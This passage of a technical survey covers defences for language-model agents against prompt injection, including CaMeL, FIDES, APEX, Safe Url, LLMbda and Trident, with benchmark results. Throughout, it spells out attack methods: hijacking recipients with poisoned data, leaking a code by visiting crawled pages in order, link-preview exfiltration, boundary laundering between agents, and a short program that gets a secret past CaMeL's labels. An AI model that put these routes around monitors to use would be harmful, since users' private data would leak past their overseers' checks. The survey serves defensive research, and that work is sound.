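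*APEX* (2026), published in October, turns the user's request into a contract before the agent reads anything untrusted. The contract lists the permitted actions and the permitted origin of each value in them. It leaves the order of steps open, unlike systems that fix the whole plan in advance. When the agent proposes an action, a checker tries to rebuild every value from the contract and a log of tool results, and rejects the action if it can't. In one example, *APEX* blocks an email after poisoned data leads the agent to add an extra recipient and include bank account numbers from the wrong rows of a table.

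*APEX* also sets traps by replacing some untrusted text that the task doesn't need with unique random tokens. If a token appears in a proposed action, the agent must have used information it didn't need for the task.

The two teams tested different agents on different attacks, so the results below do not show which system is better. "Clean" tasks contain no attack.

| System | Test | Successful attacks, without → with defence | Clean tasks completed, without → with defence |
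|---|---|---|---|
| Prismata | WebArena, with three kinds of pop-up | 85.5% → 0.7% | 29.9% → 26.6% |
| APEX | AgentDojo (tools) | 17.0% → 0% | 88.7% → 86.6% |
| APEX | ASB-OPI (tools) | 59.8% → 0% | 88.2% → 90.2% |
| APEX | MCPTox (remote tool servers) | 36.2% → 0% | 69.2% → 66.7% |
| APEX | SkillInject (packaged instructions) | 28.9% → 0.6% | 82.2% → 81.1% |

Villa and Tan ran their agent, based on GPT-5.4-mini, on working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. Their pop-ups offered a shortcut, falsely announced that the task was complete, or told the agent to ignore its instructions. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the malicious content. With the defence, the agent's completion rate on clean tasks fell by 3.3 percentage points, about a ninth of the undefended agent's rate. Model fees rose by 47% over a set of 20 tasks, even with heavy reuse of earlier labels.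 The defence neutralised the pop-up in 93.1% of cases on average, so some of the remaining attacks failed only because the agent ignored them, and a more persuasive pop-up might succeed in those cases.

Attacks against *APEX* also had a success rate of 0% on two further benchmarks, and the study compared it with 13 other defences. *APEX* again stopped every attack when the attacks were adaptive, in tests on suitable subsets of three benchmarks. On one of these subsets, adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 41% to 86% with no defence and from 11% to 26% with CaMeL, an established system that restricts how data can flow into actions.

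Neither system stops attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. An agent choosing the best-reviewed tie must read reviews, and fake ones can mislead it. *APEX* likewise excludes harm from actions and information that the user's request authorised, such as a reply based on an email thread that an attacker partly wrote. A contract for the refund agent would permit a refund when a photograph shows damage, so it would also permit one for the forged picture of the lamp.

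### Safe Url, a limit on one sink

Restricting one dangerous action is sometimes easier than restricting the whole agent. Opening a URL is one such action, because the URL can carry data. If an attacker gets an agent to open a URL that ends with the user's email address, the attacker can read the email address in the website's logs. The user may not notice this, for instance when the agent opens the URL to load an image.

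OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes Safe Url, a defence for ChatGPT that checks the exact address of a link. The agent may automatically open any address already found in public by a separate web crawler with no access to conversations or accounts, since such an address is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. For any other address, the system either tells the agent to try something else or asks the user. OpenAI considers an allow-list of reputable sites inadequate because many of them redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that users might learn to click through them. According to OpenAI, Safe Url also covers searches and page visits in its Deep Research tool. OpenAI's help pages add that sites that ask not to be catalogued always require confirmation.

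A small leak remains, because the choice of public address can carry information. Suppose an attacker publishes ten pages, one for each digit, and waits for the crawler to record them. The attacker could then inject text instructing the agent to visit the pages in the order of a six-digit security code. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Johann Rehberger's security blog Embrace The Red, suggests countering such tricks by preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. The attacker would then need sixty pages, ten for each position in the code, which is harder but still possible. The blog also warns that some of OpenAI's own developers might not know about the check and so fail to use it.

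Limiting an agent's own browsing does not stop other software from opening links the agent posts. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) describes how chat services such as Slack fetch any posted link to show a preview. If an agent posts an address containing private data, this fetch can leak the data even if the agent never opens the link. The designer must therefore also turn off previews for the agent's messages.

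### Where caps fail

An agent with a general-purpose tool, such as a shell, can often do what its other tools forbid. A shell is a program that runs almost any text command, and OpenAI warns that combining one with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls. If the refund agent had both and could read the payment credential, it could contact the payment service directly. This would bypass a $200 limit in its refund tool, but not one inside the payment service.

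Some harm has no natural unit to cap. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that renews a subscription so that it can keep working. The supplier is approved and the price is within the limit, but the agent has committed the company to a contract. Similarly, the refund agent could email a customer a promise of free replacements for life, which would add nothing to the day's refund total. Limiting the number of emails would not help, because one is enough. The shop would need a rule about what the agent may promise, or a person to approve unusual messages.

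An attacker can also divide a large harm into small permitted actions. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "temporal splitting" and points out that it defeats monitors that consider each step separately. The paper's system translates each proposed action into logical constraints and blocks it if the resulting state would break a safety rule. In a test with multi-step money transfers, no attack succeeded and the system blocked no legitimate transfers. A limit on a running total is a simple version of this remedy, but the total must cover the right group of actions. For example, one person with 25 accounts can get around a limit per customer but not the shop's daily ceiling.

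A model can write the wrong limits. Villa and Tan compared six models' labels with those of a human expert on 20 page views. The most cautious model, GPT-5.4-nano, was wrong about roughly 1.3% of the elements it allowed, or about one on a page with 80 allowed elements. It also withheld about 17% of the elements that the expert would have allowed. The structural checks have gaps too. In a sample of 90,408 passages of untrusted content, 15 enclosed a button or similar control with no earlier warning that a stranger had written the surrounding text. Such passages are very rare on ordinary pages, but an attacker can search for pages that contain them.

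*APEX* writes the contract before the agent reads any text from attackers, so they can't influence it. The model may still misread an ambiguous request and permit too much, which an attacker can then exploit. For some requests, a complete contract can't be written that early. If a user tells an agent to carry out the to-do items in an email, for example, the permissions it needs depend on what the email contains.

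## Fixing the plan before untrusted content is read

An attacker can still get an agent with tight permissions to do anything those permissions allow, because the model that chooses the next step has read the attacker's text. Designers can prevent this by having one model choose all the steps from the user's request before the system reads any untrusted content.

### From two models to a program

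In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. The *planner* takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted content. A *quarantined model* with no tools reads that content instead. Ordinary software, which Willison called the controller, passes material between the two models and shows the planner only variable names in its place.

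Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The planner tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as `VAR1`, then to have the quarantined model summarise `VAR1`. The controller replaces `VAR1` with the email's text, runs the quarantined model and stores the summary as `VAR2`. The planner then tells the controller to display `VAR2`. The planner never sees the email or the summary, so an instruction in the email can't reach it. Willison's one exception is that the planner may see an answer from a fixed set of categories, once the software has checked that the answer belongs to the set.

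Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner would undo the protection.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind that introduced a system called CaMeL, describes a further weakness of fixing the plan in advance. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to find both, fetch the document and send it. But an attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, so the assistant follows the correct steps and sends the document to the attacker.

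*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how CaMeL deals with this. The planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which values came from which others. Each value carries *capabilities*, which in CaMeL are tags, not the unforgeable tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder described. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that one tag records where the value came from and another records who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call based on the arguments and their tags. If the policy for email requires a trusted recipient, an address that the quarantined model found in the meeting notes fails the check, and the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

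### One refund request

The shop, not the customer, gives the refund agent its trusted instructions. The planner therefore works from a standing instruction to refund items that arrive damaged, and might write this program:

```python
email = get_next_complaint()
order = get_latest_order(email.sender)
damaged = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Did this item arrive damaged?",
    [email.text, email.photos],
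    answer_type=YesOrNo)
if damaged:
    issue_refund(order.number, amount=order.price)
    send_email(to=email.sender, body=REFUND_LETTER)
else:
    pass_to_staff(email)
```

Suppose the next complaint is the false one about the $180 lamp, with its forged photograph and its claim that a manager approved $2,000. This time the attacker adds an instruction to email the shop's customer list to another address.

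The interpreter fetches the email and tags its text and photograph as coming from the customer. It treats the sender's address as trusted because the mail server has verified it. It then looks up the sender's latest order. The price gets one tag naming the shop's database as its source and another listing the customer and the shop's staff as permitted readers. The lookup tool has to tag each field separately, because the same record may hold a delivery note that the customer typed at checkout.

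Next, the quarantined model reads the email. It may follow the instruction about the customer list, but it has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only a yes or no from it. The claim about $2,000 has no effect for the same reason. The forged photograph does deceive the model, which returns yes, and the interpreter moves on to the refund. The shop's policy requires the order number and amount to come from the shop's own records, and they do, so the interpreter pays $180 and sends the standard letter. If the program had taken the refund amount from the quarantined model, that amount would have carried the customer's tag and the policy would have blocked the payment.

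The attacker still gets $180 for an intact lamp, but the customer list was never at risk, because no line of the program sends it anywhere.

### What the design guarantees

Engineers call this property *control-flow integrity*. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the planner fixing which function calls run, in what order and under what conditions. The guarantee is that untrusted content cannot add an action that is not in the plan. This can be stated as a bound in which *X* is everything an attacker can place in tool results, *H* is the number of tool calls outside the plan, and *B* is zero.

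The planner finishes writing the program before the system reads anything the attacker wrote, so the attacker's text cannot change the program. The interpreter runs only that program, and the quarantined model cannot call tools. The guarantee therefore holds even if the attacker completely controls the quarantined model.

The guarantee requires that the user's request and the tool descriptions contain no text from an attacker. A user who pastes a stranger's message into the request gives the stranger a way to influence the planner. The interpreter must also run the program as written, and the tools must behave as described. The guarantee doesn't depend on the planner writing a good plan, but a bad plan can do harm even without an attacker.

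An attacker can still change the values that pass through the plan, and can use *branch steering* to choose which of its existing branches runs. The guarantee also doesn't cover text meant for the user. A misleading summary involves no dangerous tool call, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded such harms.

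False values can also leak private data. Dongol assumes the worst case, in which the attacker chooses the quarantined model's answer based on everything in the query. If the query contains private records as well as a stranger's email, the answer can contain those records, and a later step may send it to the stranger. Designers should therefore give the quarantined model only the data each question needs.

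Dongol also analyses a simpler design in which the model that reads the email could still attempt extra tool calls, but a monitor takes its tools away. The proofs show that the monitor must permanently withdraw every tool an injection could use, and must do so no later than the first untrusted read. Injections then cause no new leaks, provided that each one triggers a single call and the model's decision to obey does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses. Withdrawing the tools just after the email arrives is too late, even if the agent has not yet looked up anything private, because it may remember secrets from an earlier session. However, an agent that loses its email tool when it reads a message cannot reply to that message, whereas the refund program can because the planner decided on the reply in advance.

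### Results on AgentDojo

*Trident* (November 2026) compares CaMeL with an undefended agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, chat, banking and travel tasks. The results for agents under attack come from 909 runs.

| Model | Successful attacks, without → with CaMeL | Clean tasks completed, without → with CaMeL | Tasks completed under attack, without → with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% → 0% | 82.5% → 42.3% | 56.9% → 46.4% |
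| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% → 0% | 86.6% → 46.4% | 86.8% → 50.8% |

In other recent tests, CaMeL also stopped nearly all of these attacks but failed at least half of the tasks. In a comparison by Hempel and colleagues, with CaMeL's policies enforced, attack success fell from 28.3% to 0.4% and completion of clean tasks fell from 87.0% to 40.4%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, which completed 29 of the 97 clean tasks.

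With Claude Sonnet 4.5, CaMeL reduced utility by 40 percentage points and prevented no attacks, because the model already resisted all of them. This result reflects the weakness of AgentDojo's attacks more than the strength of the model. Developers now train models against attacks of this kind, which is why *Trident* avoids the newest models. The case for CaMeL depends on attacks that no benchmark includes yet. Adaptive attacks in the *APEX* tests also sometimes succeeded against CaMeL. An attack can reach its goal by changing a value inside the plan, without breaking control-flow integrity.

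### Agents that operate a screen

On AgentDojo, the planner can write a short program because each tool has a fixed meaning. An agent that operates a computer through its screen mostly clicks and types, and the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that many actions also become visible only after earlier ones. A planner that never sees the screen has to anticipate what might be there.

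Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to operate a computer by following a branching plan written in advance. At each stage, a quarantined vision model first describes the screen. A second query compares the description with a prediction, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and returns true or false. The interpreter uses the answer to choose a branch, then clicks or types at coordinates that the vision model supplies. The planner's standing instructions include routines for common events such as cookie banners and failed clicks. The system completed 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts with this method, compared with 11 without it.

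The resulting plans are long, averaging 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 on AgentDojo. About half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that did not run.

The team tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Their headline result is that it kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 109 automatically graded tasks on its own, and the isolated version completed 62 of them within five attempts and 31, or 28%, on the first. Reaching 57% requires a way to pick out the successful attempt, so 28% is closer to what a user would get.

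The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A variant based on FIDES, which consults the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many. The quality of the results depended mostly on the planner. When the team swapped the model that read the screen, success on a shared set of 60 tasks stayed between 65% and 68% over five attempts. Better planners should therefore improve the results without changes to the security design.

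The team left out CaMeL's data policies because a rule about clicks is of little use when a click's effect isn't known in advance. The guarantee here covers only control flow.

### Several agents working together

Many systems divide work among agents, with an orchestrator delegating to specialists. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that running CaMeL on every agent does not protect the whole system. The researchers asked an orchestrator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicants from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The instruction never reached the orchestrator's planner, but the planner's program pasted the summary into a message to a notification agent. That agent's planner treated the message as a request from its user and wrote a program that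 also emailed the applicants' data to the outside address.

The researchers call this *boundary laundering*. They prove that in any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data shape another agent's plan. The proof assumes that users can request any tool and can have an agent pass one tool's result to another.

The proposed remedy splits each message that one agent sends another into an instruction and data. The receiving agent's planner reads the instruction, which must not depend on the output of any tool. The data travels separately, with its tags attached, as named variables that the planner can use without reading their values. The interpreter enforces this separation.

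Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialist agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with the new protocol. All the attacks that beat the separately protected agents used boundary laundering.

On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, separate protection lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and the new protocol lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Fixed plans thus seem to lower task completion less as planners improve. But most of the failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data, and some tasks turned out to need another step only after a tool had returned its result. A better planner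 can anticipate only some of those steps.

### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks its policies one call at a time, while the program runs. This doesn't suit a rule such as "every complaint ends in a refund or a transfer to staff", because an agent can break the rule without making any forbidden call. CaMeLoT, built by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks such rules before the program starts.

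It converts the program into a finite-state machine, which represents every point the program can reach and every possible step between points. Labels record which tool runs at each point and whether its arguments are trusted. A model checker, which is software that searches all the paths through such a machine, then tests rules written in temporal logic. One rule for the refund agent could be:

AG(issue_refund ⇒ damage_checked)

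AG means "at every point on every path", so the rule forbids any path that pays before asking about damage. The operator AF means "eventually, on every path", and can express the rule about how complaints must end. When a plan breaks a rule, the model checker returns a path that breaks it, and the planner uses that path to repair the program. This happens before any tool has run, so there are no actions to undo.

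CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of the 28 security policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts known only during the run, such as who has access to a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check those. The researchers wrote seven unsafe versions of a plan for responding to a hacked computer, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified CaMeL caught one. They chose rules that CaMeL cannot naturally express, so the test is weak evidence of how often real plans are unsafe.

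The method sometimes rejects safe plans because it assumes that a loop may run any number of times. It also can verify only that the refund program includes a question about damage, not that the answer will be true.

### Tasks that only untrusted content can specify

The most serious objection to fixed plans is that some requests do not contain enough information to plan from. If a user says "do what this email asks", the planner can plan no further than opening the email.

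Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way, so that benchmark mostly misses this problem. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, covering shopping, GitHub and daily life. CaMeL completed none of them with any of four models, while an undefended agent using GPT-4o completed 53%. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that is little reason to recommend it when it completed no tasks.

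*Trident* introduces a similar benchmark, in which part of the plan depends on untrusted content in 43 of 45 tasks. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 7.4% of these tasks without an attack, while the undefended agent completed about 86%. In nearly half of CaMeL's runs, its policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data.

The same work classifies requests by how much they leave open. "Email Jane that I'll be 15 minutes late" leaves nothing open. "Finish the tasks in Jane's email about the weekend buffet" fixes the sender and subject but not the actions. "Do what Jane's email says" fixes only the source of the instructions, so no policy can reliably separate what the user wanted from what an attacker added. The objection is correct for requests of this last kind, but there are partial solutions for requests like the buffet one, each with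 drawbacks.

Foerster and colleagues found that a planner can plan many tasks that seem to depend on the screen if it writes branches for enough possibilities in advance. The added branches make plans longer and require more resources, and each one is another path that an attacker might select.

A system can ask the user to approve actions that untrusted content suggests, but the attacker can then try to deceive the user, and users tire of frequent requests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* describes the deepest open problem in this area as the lack of a principled account of which tasks can be secured when their actions depend on untrusted content.

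*Trident* offers a third answer, which is to let the planner learn a limited amount from untrusted content. Its planner can revise the plan during the task, but sees only answers from fixed lists. Software charges each answer to a budget measured in bits. A yes or no costs 1 bit, and a choice among *n* options costs about log₂ *n*, so a choice among three caterers costs about 1.58. Signals that an attacker can influence, such as whether a call failed, are charged at 1 bit each to a second budget. If the two budgets are β and σ, and the models' random choices and the user's decisions stay fixed, an attacker can produce at most this many different sequences of visible actions:

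2^(β + σ)

With both budgets at zero, there is only one sequence, so the attacker cannot influence what the agent visibly does. Rules written in advance also limit what each sequence can contain. For a caterer's invoice, a rule might allow one payment of up to $5,000 to an account in the company's vendor records. The email can then influence which vendor gets paid but cannot supply a new account number.

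Under attack, Trident completed between 54% and 74% of the benchmark's tasks, depending on the model. Between 3.4% and 4.8% of attacks succeeded when a simulated user approved every request, and none succeeded when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. Each run involved about one request for approval and cost between $0.10 and $0.24, compared with less than $0.05 for the undefended agent.

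The budgets contributed little to the results because the researchers had set them too high to stop anything. A typical run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals. Even the low end, 24 bits in total, allows nearly 17 million sequences. The researchers credit the hidden text, the rules and the user's review for the results. On requests such as "do what this email says", between 13.9% and 27.8% of attacks succeeded when the user approved everything.

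### Patterns for narrower agents

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model. They advise building agents that do less, and describe six patterns. Two are the dual-model design and its extension to a full program, as in CaMeL, and the other four are simpler.

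| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Influence the choice, if the attacker wrote the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and a later step combines the answers | Get the answer for the attacker's own document wrong |
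| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps taken before the deletion |

In the map-reduce example, an assistant looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. One model reads each file and classifies it as an invoice or not. The model can misclassify a malicious file as an invoice, but that file cannot affect how the assistant treats any other file.

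The refund agent's task is narrow enough for an action selector. The model would read the complaint and choose between a refund and a transfer to staff, and ordinary software would look up the order, pay its recorded price and send the standard letter. This design would protect the customer list as well as the CaMeL program does and would be much simpler, but it would also refund $180 in response to the forged photograph.

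## Tracking and measuring the influence of untrusted data

A fixed plan determines which actions can run, but an attacker can still influence the values that go into them. Software can track that influence by giving each value an *integrity label* that records whether untrusted data affected it. CaMeL's tags do this for agents, and the idea comes from work on military computers in the 1970s.

### How labels combine

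MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) dealt with improper changes to data, a threat that secrecy rules did not cover. For example, a database of interstate transport routes is not secret, and many programs need to read it, but a saboteur who changed it could disrupt logistics in a national emergency.

MITRE's solution, known as the Biba model, gives every program and file an integrity level. Under one version, the *low-water mark* policy, a program's level drops to that of the least trusted file it has read, and the program can change only files at or below its own level. MITRE proved that if information passes from one file to another, through any number of programs, the last file's level cannot be higher than the first's.

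The policy is awkward in practice, as MITRE admitted. A program that reads one low-level file may lose the ability to change files it needs until it is restarted. An AI agent that loses its email tool after reading a stranger's message has the same problem.

Labels for AI agents often have just two levels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), as in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). Anything computed from both is untrusted:

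T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

The symbol ⊔, called a join, means "combined with". A finer label lists everyone who could have written a value, and combining two values merges their lists. When a language model produces an output, software usually cannot tell which parts of the input affected it, so the cautious rule gives the output the combined label of everything the model read.

A sink can then reject low-integrity values, which is how the shop's policy would block a refund amount that came from a customer's email.

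Designers use labels to enforce *noninterference*, a property that dates from 1982. For integrity, it requires that two runs that differ only in their untrusted inputs produce the same trusted outputs. This is too strict for the refund agent, because whether it pays has to depend on what the customer sent. Li, Mao and Zdancewic object in *Information Integrity Policies* that noninterference is also a weaker notion of integrity than practice needs. For example, a price that a shop employee mistypes is wrong even though no untrusted data influenced it.

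*Endorsement* is a deliberate decision to treat an untrusted value as trusted after a check. In the refund program shown earlier, the payment depends on the quarantined model's yes or no about a customer's photograph, so a policy that checked the labels of conditions as well as amounts would block every refund unless the designer endorsed that answer. Endorsing the answer gives up noninterference for everything it affects. Checking that the answer is either yes or no restricts its form but provides no evidence that it is true.

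### How FIDES works

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies these labels to agents. Its planner chooses one tool call at a time, instead of writing a whole program in advance as CaMeL's does, and can take some results into account. The surrounding software keeps untrusted text out of the planner's input.

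Suppose a user asks the agent to check the latest three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting it finds to the calendar. The mail tool returns the emails with a label on each field. FIDES compares each label with the label on the planner's context, which is everything the planner has read so far. The body of an email is untrusted and would lower the context's integrity, so FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still read the trusted fields.

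The planner then uses a quarantined model to check whether there is a meeting request. The software restricts the answer to yes or no and stores it in a new variable, labeled as untrusted and as having only two possible values. The planner must inspect this variable to decide what to do next, which lets one untrusted bit into its context. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable, and the planner passes that variable's name to the calendar tool.

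Before any tool runs, a policy engine checks the label of the call and the label of each argument. The call's label shows what influenced the decision to make it. A policy can therefore require that the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient be trusted, while allowing untrusted text in the message. A separate confidentiality policy lets data leave only if every recipient has permission to read it. That policy cannot stop an injection from triggering a message, but it limits what the message can disclose.

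Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The basic planner in the table reads everything directly. The variable-passing planner hides all untrusted results and cannot query them. Completion rates were measured without attacks and are unweighted averages over the benchmark's four task groups.

| Planner | Successful attacks, without → with policy checks | Tasks completed, without → with policy checks |
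|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 → 0 | 84.3% → 41.9% |
| Variable-passing | 0 → 0 | 46.5% → 45.9% |
| FIDES | 21 → 0 | 60.6% → 50.0% |

Hiding text was not enough to make FIDES secure, because without policy checks its planner could reveal a hidden variable, read the injection and follow it. With the checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner under the same checks, and 16 points more when both used OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. It still completed far fewer than the unprotected basic planner. Many of its failures were intended. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

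The zeros depend partly on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every attack in the test. A designer without a list of attacks may miss a field. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its checks on, but the researchers discounted such cases after inspecting them, because the policy had blocked or permitted the action or because the attack had changed only some text.

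### Influence through branches

Labels are easy to track when a program copies or combines values. They are harder to track through an *implicit flow*, in which a value reveals or depends on which branch of a program ran. For example, a program might send an email only if an account balance exceeds some threshold. Even if the email doesn't contain the balance, its arrival reveals that the balance is above the threshold. CaMeL blocks this simple case by treating everything inside the branch as secret.

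Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, show that a slightly longer program gets past CaMeL's labels. It works like this:

```python
rich = True
tmp = True
if account.balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(attacker, "rich")
```

If the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false and gets a secret label. The program then skips the line that sets `rich` to false. CaMeL raises a variable's label only in a branch that runs, so `rich` stays true and public, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, `tmp` stays true, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. The attacker learns whether the balance is high, even though `rich` never had a secret label. Programming-language researchers have known about this kind of leak for decades.

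The same gap affects integrity. If the first condition tested a customer's claim of damage and the last line paid a refund, the untrusted claim would determine whether the refund was paid, through a variable labelled as trusted. An attacker cannot insert such code into CaMeL's plan, but the planner might write it by accident, or hostile text might get into the user's request.

Garby and colleagues also found a leak outside CaMeL's interpreter. When a program fails, an ordinary Python loop that does not track labels tries again. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. A one-bit leak is usually tolerable, but the loop could repeat it until the whole secret had been revealed.

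FIDES deliberately does not track implicit flows. Costa and colleagues prove a property weaker than noninterference, *explicit secrecy*, which covers data that moves directly from one place to another. An observer of the sequence of tool calls may still infer a little from the agent's decisions. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would essentially forbid any call with publicly visible effects after any call that might read a secret, and few useful agents could work that way.

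### What the LLMbda theorem guarantees

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents that also tracks implicit flows. It labels both values and the program's current position, which it labels with whatever influenced the decision to get there. It also stops a program that tries to change something public because of a secret. In one example, a program asks a model to remember that *x* is false and then, only if a secret is true, sends a second message asking it to set *x* to true. The interpreter stops the program at the second message. Relabelling the conversation as secret at that point would not be enough, because the conversation would stay public whenever the secret was false, and that difference would leak the secret.

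The central theorem is a version of noninterference for programs that use random models. Take an observer who can see only values up to some label, and two starting states that look identical to that observer. Let *μ* and *ν* be the probabilities of what the observer finally sees in each case. These may add up to less than 1, since some runs never finish or break a policy and stop. The theorem guarantees that a single distribution *ω*, with total probability at most 1, is at least as large as both *μ* and *ν* for every outcome. It follows that

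Δ(*μ*, *ν*) ≤ (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2

Here Δ is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the chances that a run does not finish. If every run finishes, the observer sees the same probabilities in both cases. If 10% of runs fail to finish in one case and none in the other, Δ is at most 0.05.

The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes during the run. The proof assistant Lean has checked it, and the proofs describe the same interpreter that runs the agents. The theorem relies on the designer to label the inputs correctly.

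Endorsement requires a separate theorem, which guarantees that secrets cannot reach public outputs, however the program endorses untrusted data and whatever data the attacker supplies. The theorem does not cover integrity, because endorsement exists to relax it. If the shop wrote its refund agent in LLMbda, endorsing a false "yes, damaged" could still cost the shop $180, but it could not expose another customer's address, provided the address had a secret label.

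The researchers also built an agent in LLMbda, called Randori, and ran it three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Randori first tests its plan in a simulated environment, so that error messages from the real one cannot influence the code. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, it completed 36 of 48 runs, compared with 32 for CaMeL without its policies and 18 with them. These comparisons are rough because the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. Without the ability to endorse data, Randori completed 30 runs instead of 36 with one model, and 26 instead of 31 with another.

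### Comparing an agent with a reference agent

Noninterference also rejects agents that disclose information on purpose. Suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. Her calendar then affects what strangers receive, which noninterference forbids. An exception for calendars would allow this, but someone would have to write exceptions for every task.

Relative security avoids this by comparing the agent with a reference agent. Researchers devised the criterion for programs on processors that run some instructions before knowing whether they will be needed, and Dongol applies it to AI agents. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can use an injection to distinguish two values of a secret, some input to the reference agent would also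 distinguish them. An email containing "send your calendar" therefore causes no violation, because the attacker could have learned the same thing by asking for a meeting. An injection that makes the agent add Alice's password-reset code to the reply is a violation, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

Whether an agent is relatively secure can depend on what the attacker observes. In one example, Alice approves the exact text of a reply, and the monitor allows one message with that text. An injection tries to send a private value instead, and the monitor blocks it unless the value happens to equal the approved reply. Either way, the attacker receives the same single message, but it arrives one step earlier if the two are equal. An attacker who can measure the timing therefore learns whether they match, so the agent is relatively secure against an attacker who sees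 only the message but not against one who also sees when it was sent.

Dongol proved or refuted relative security for 25 example agents, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has checked the whole theory. The criterion does not cover hijacking that leaks nothing, and it also does not measure how much leaks. Suppose the plan lets a stranger guess a four-digit PIN once and learn whether the guess was right. The stranger can tell any two PINs apart by guessing one of them, so an agent that an injection tricks into sending the whole PIN still counts as relatively secure, even though the PIN contains about 13.3 bits and the answer to one guess reveals at most 1. Dongol points out this weakness and defines a stricter version in which the reference agent's input may not depend on the secret.

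### Counting the attacker's choices

Information theory can measure how much untrusted data influences a system. Trident's bit budgets rest on the reasoning that an attacker who can influence the system only through a *k*-bit channel can choose among at most 2^*k* outcomes, provided the trusted data and the models' random choices stay fixed.

Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, call this kind of influence *contamination*. They define it as the amount a user could learn about the untrusted inputs by looking at the trusted inputs and outputs. Its average over all runs is the conditional mutual information

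*C* = *I*(*U*in, *T*out | *T*in)

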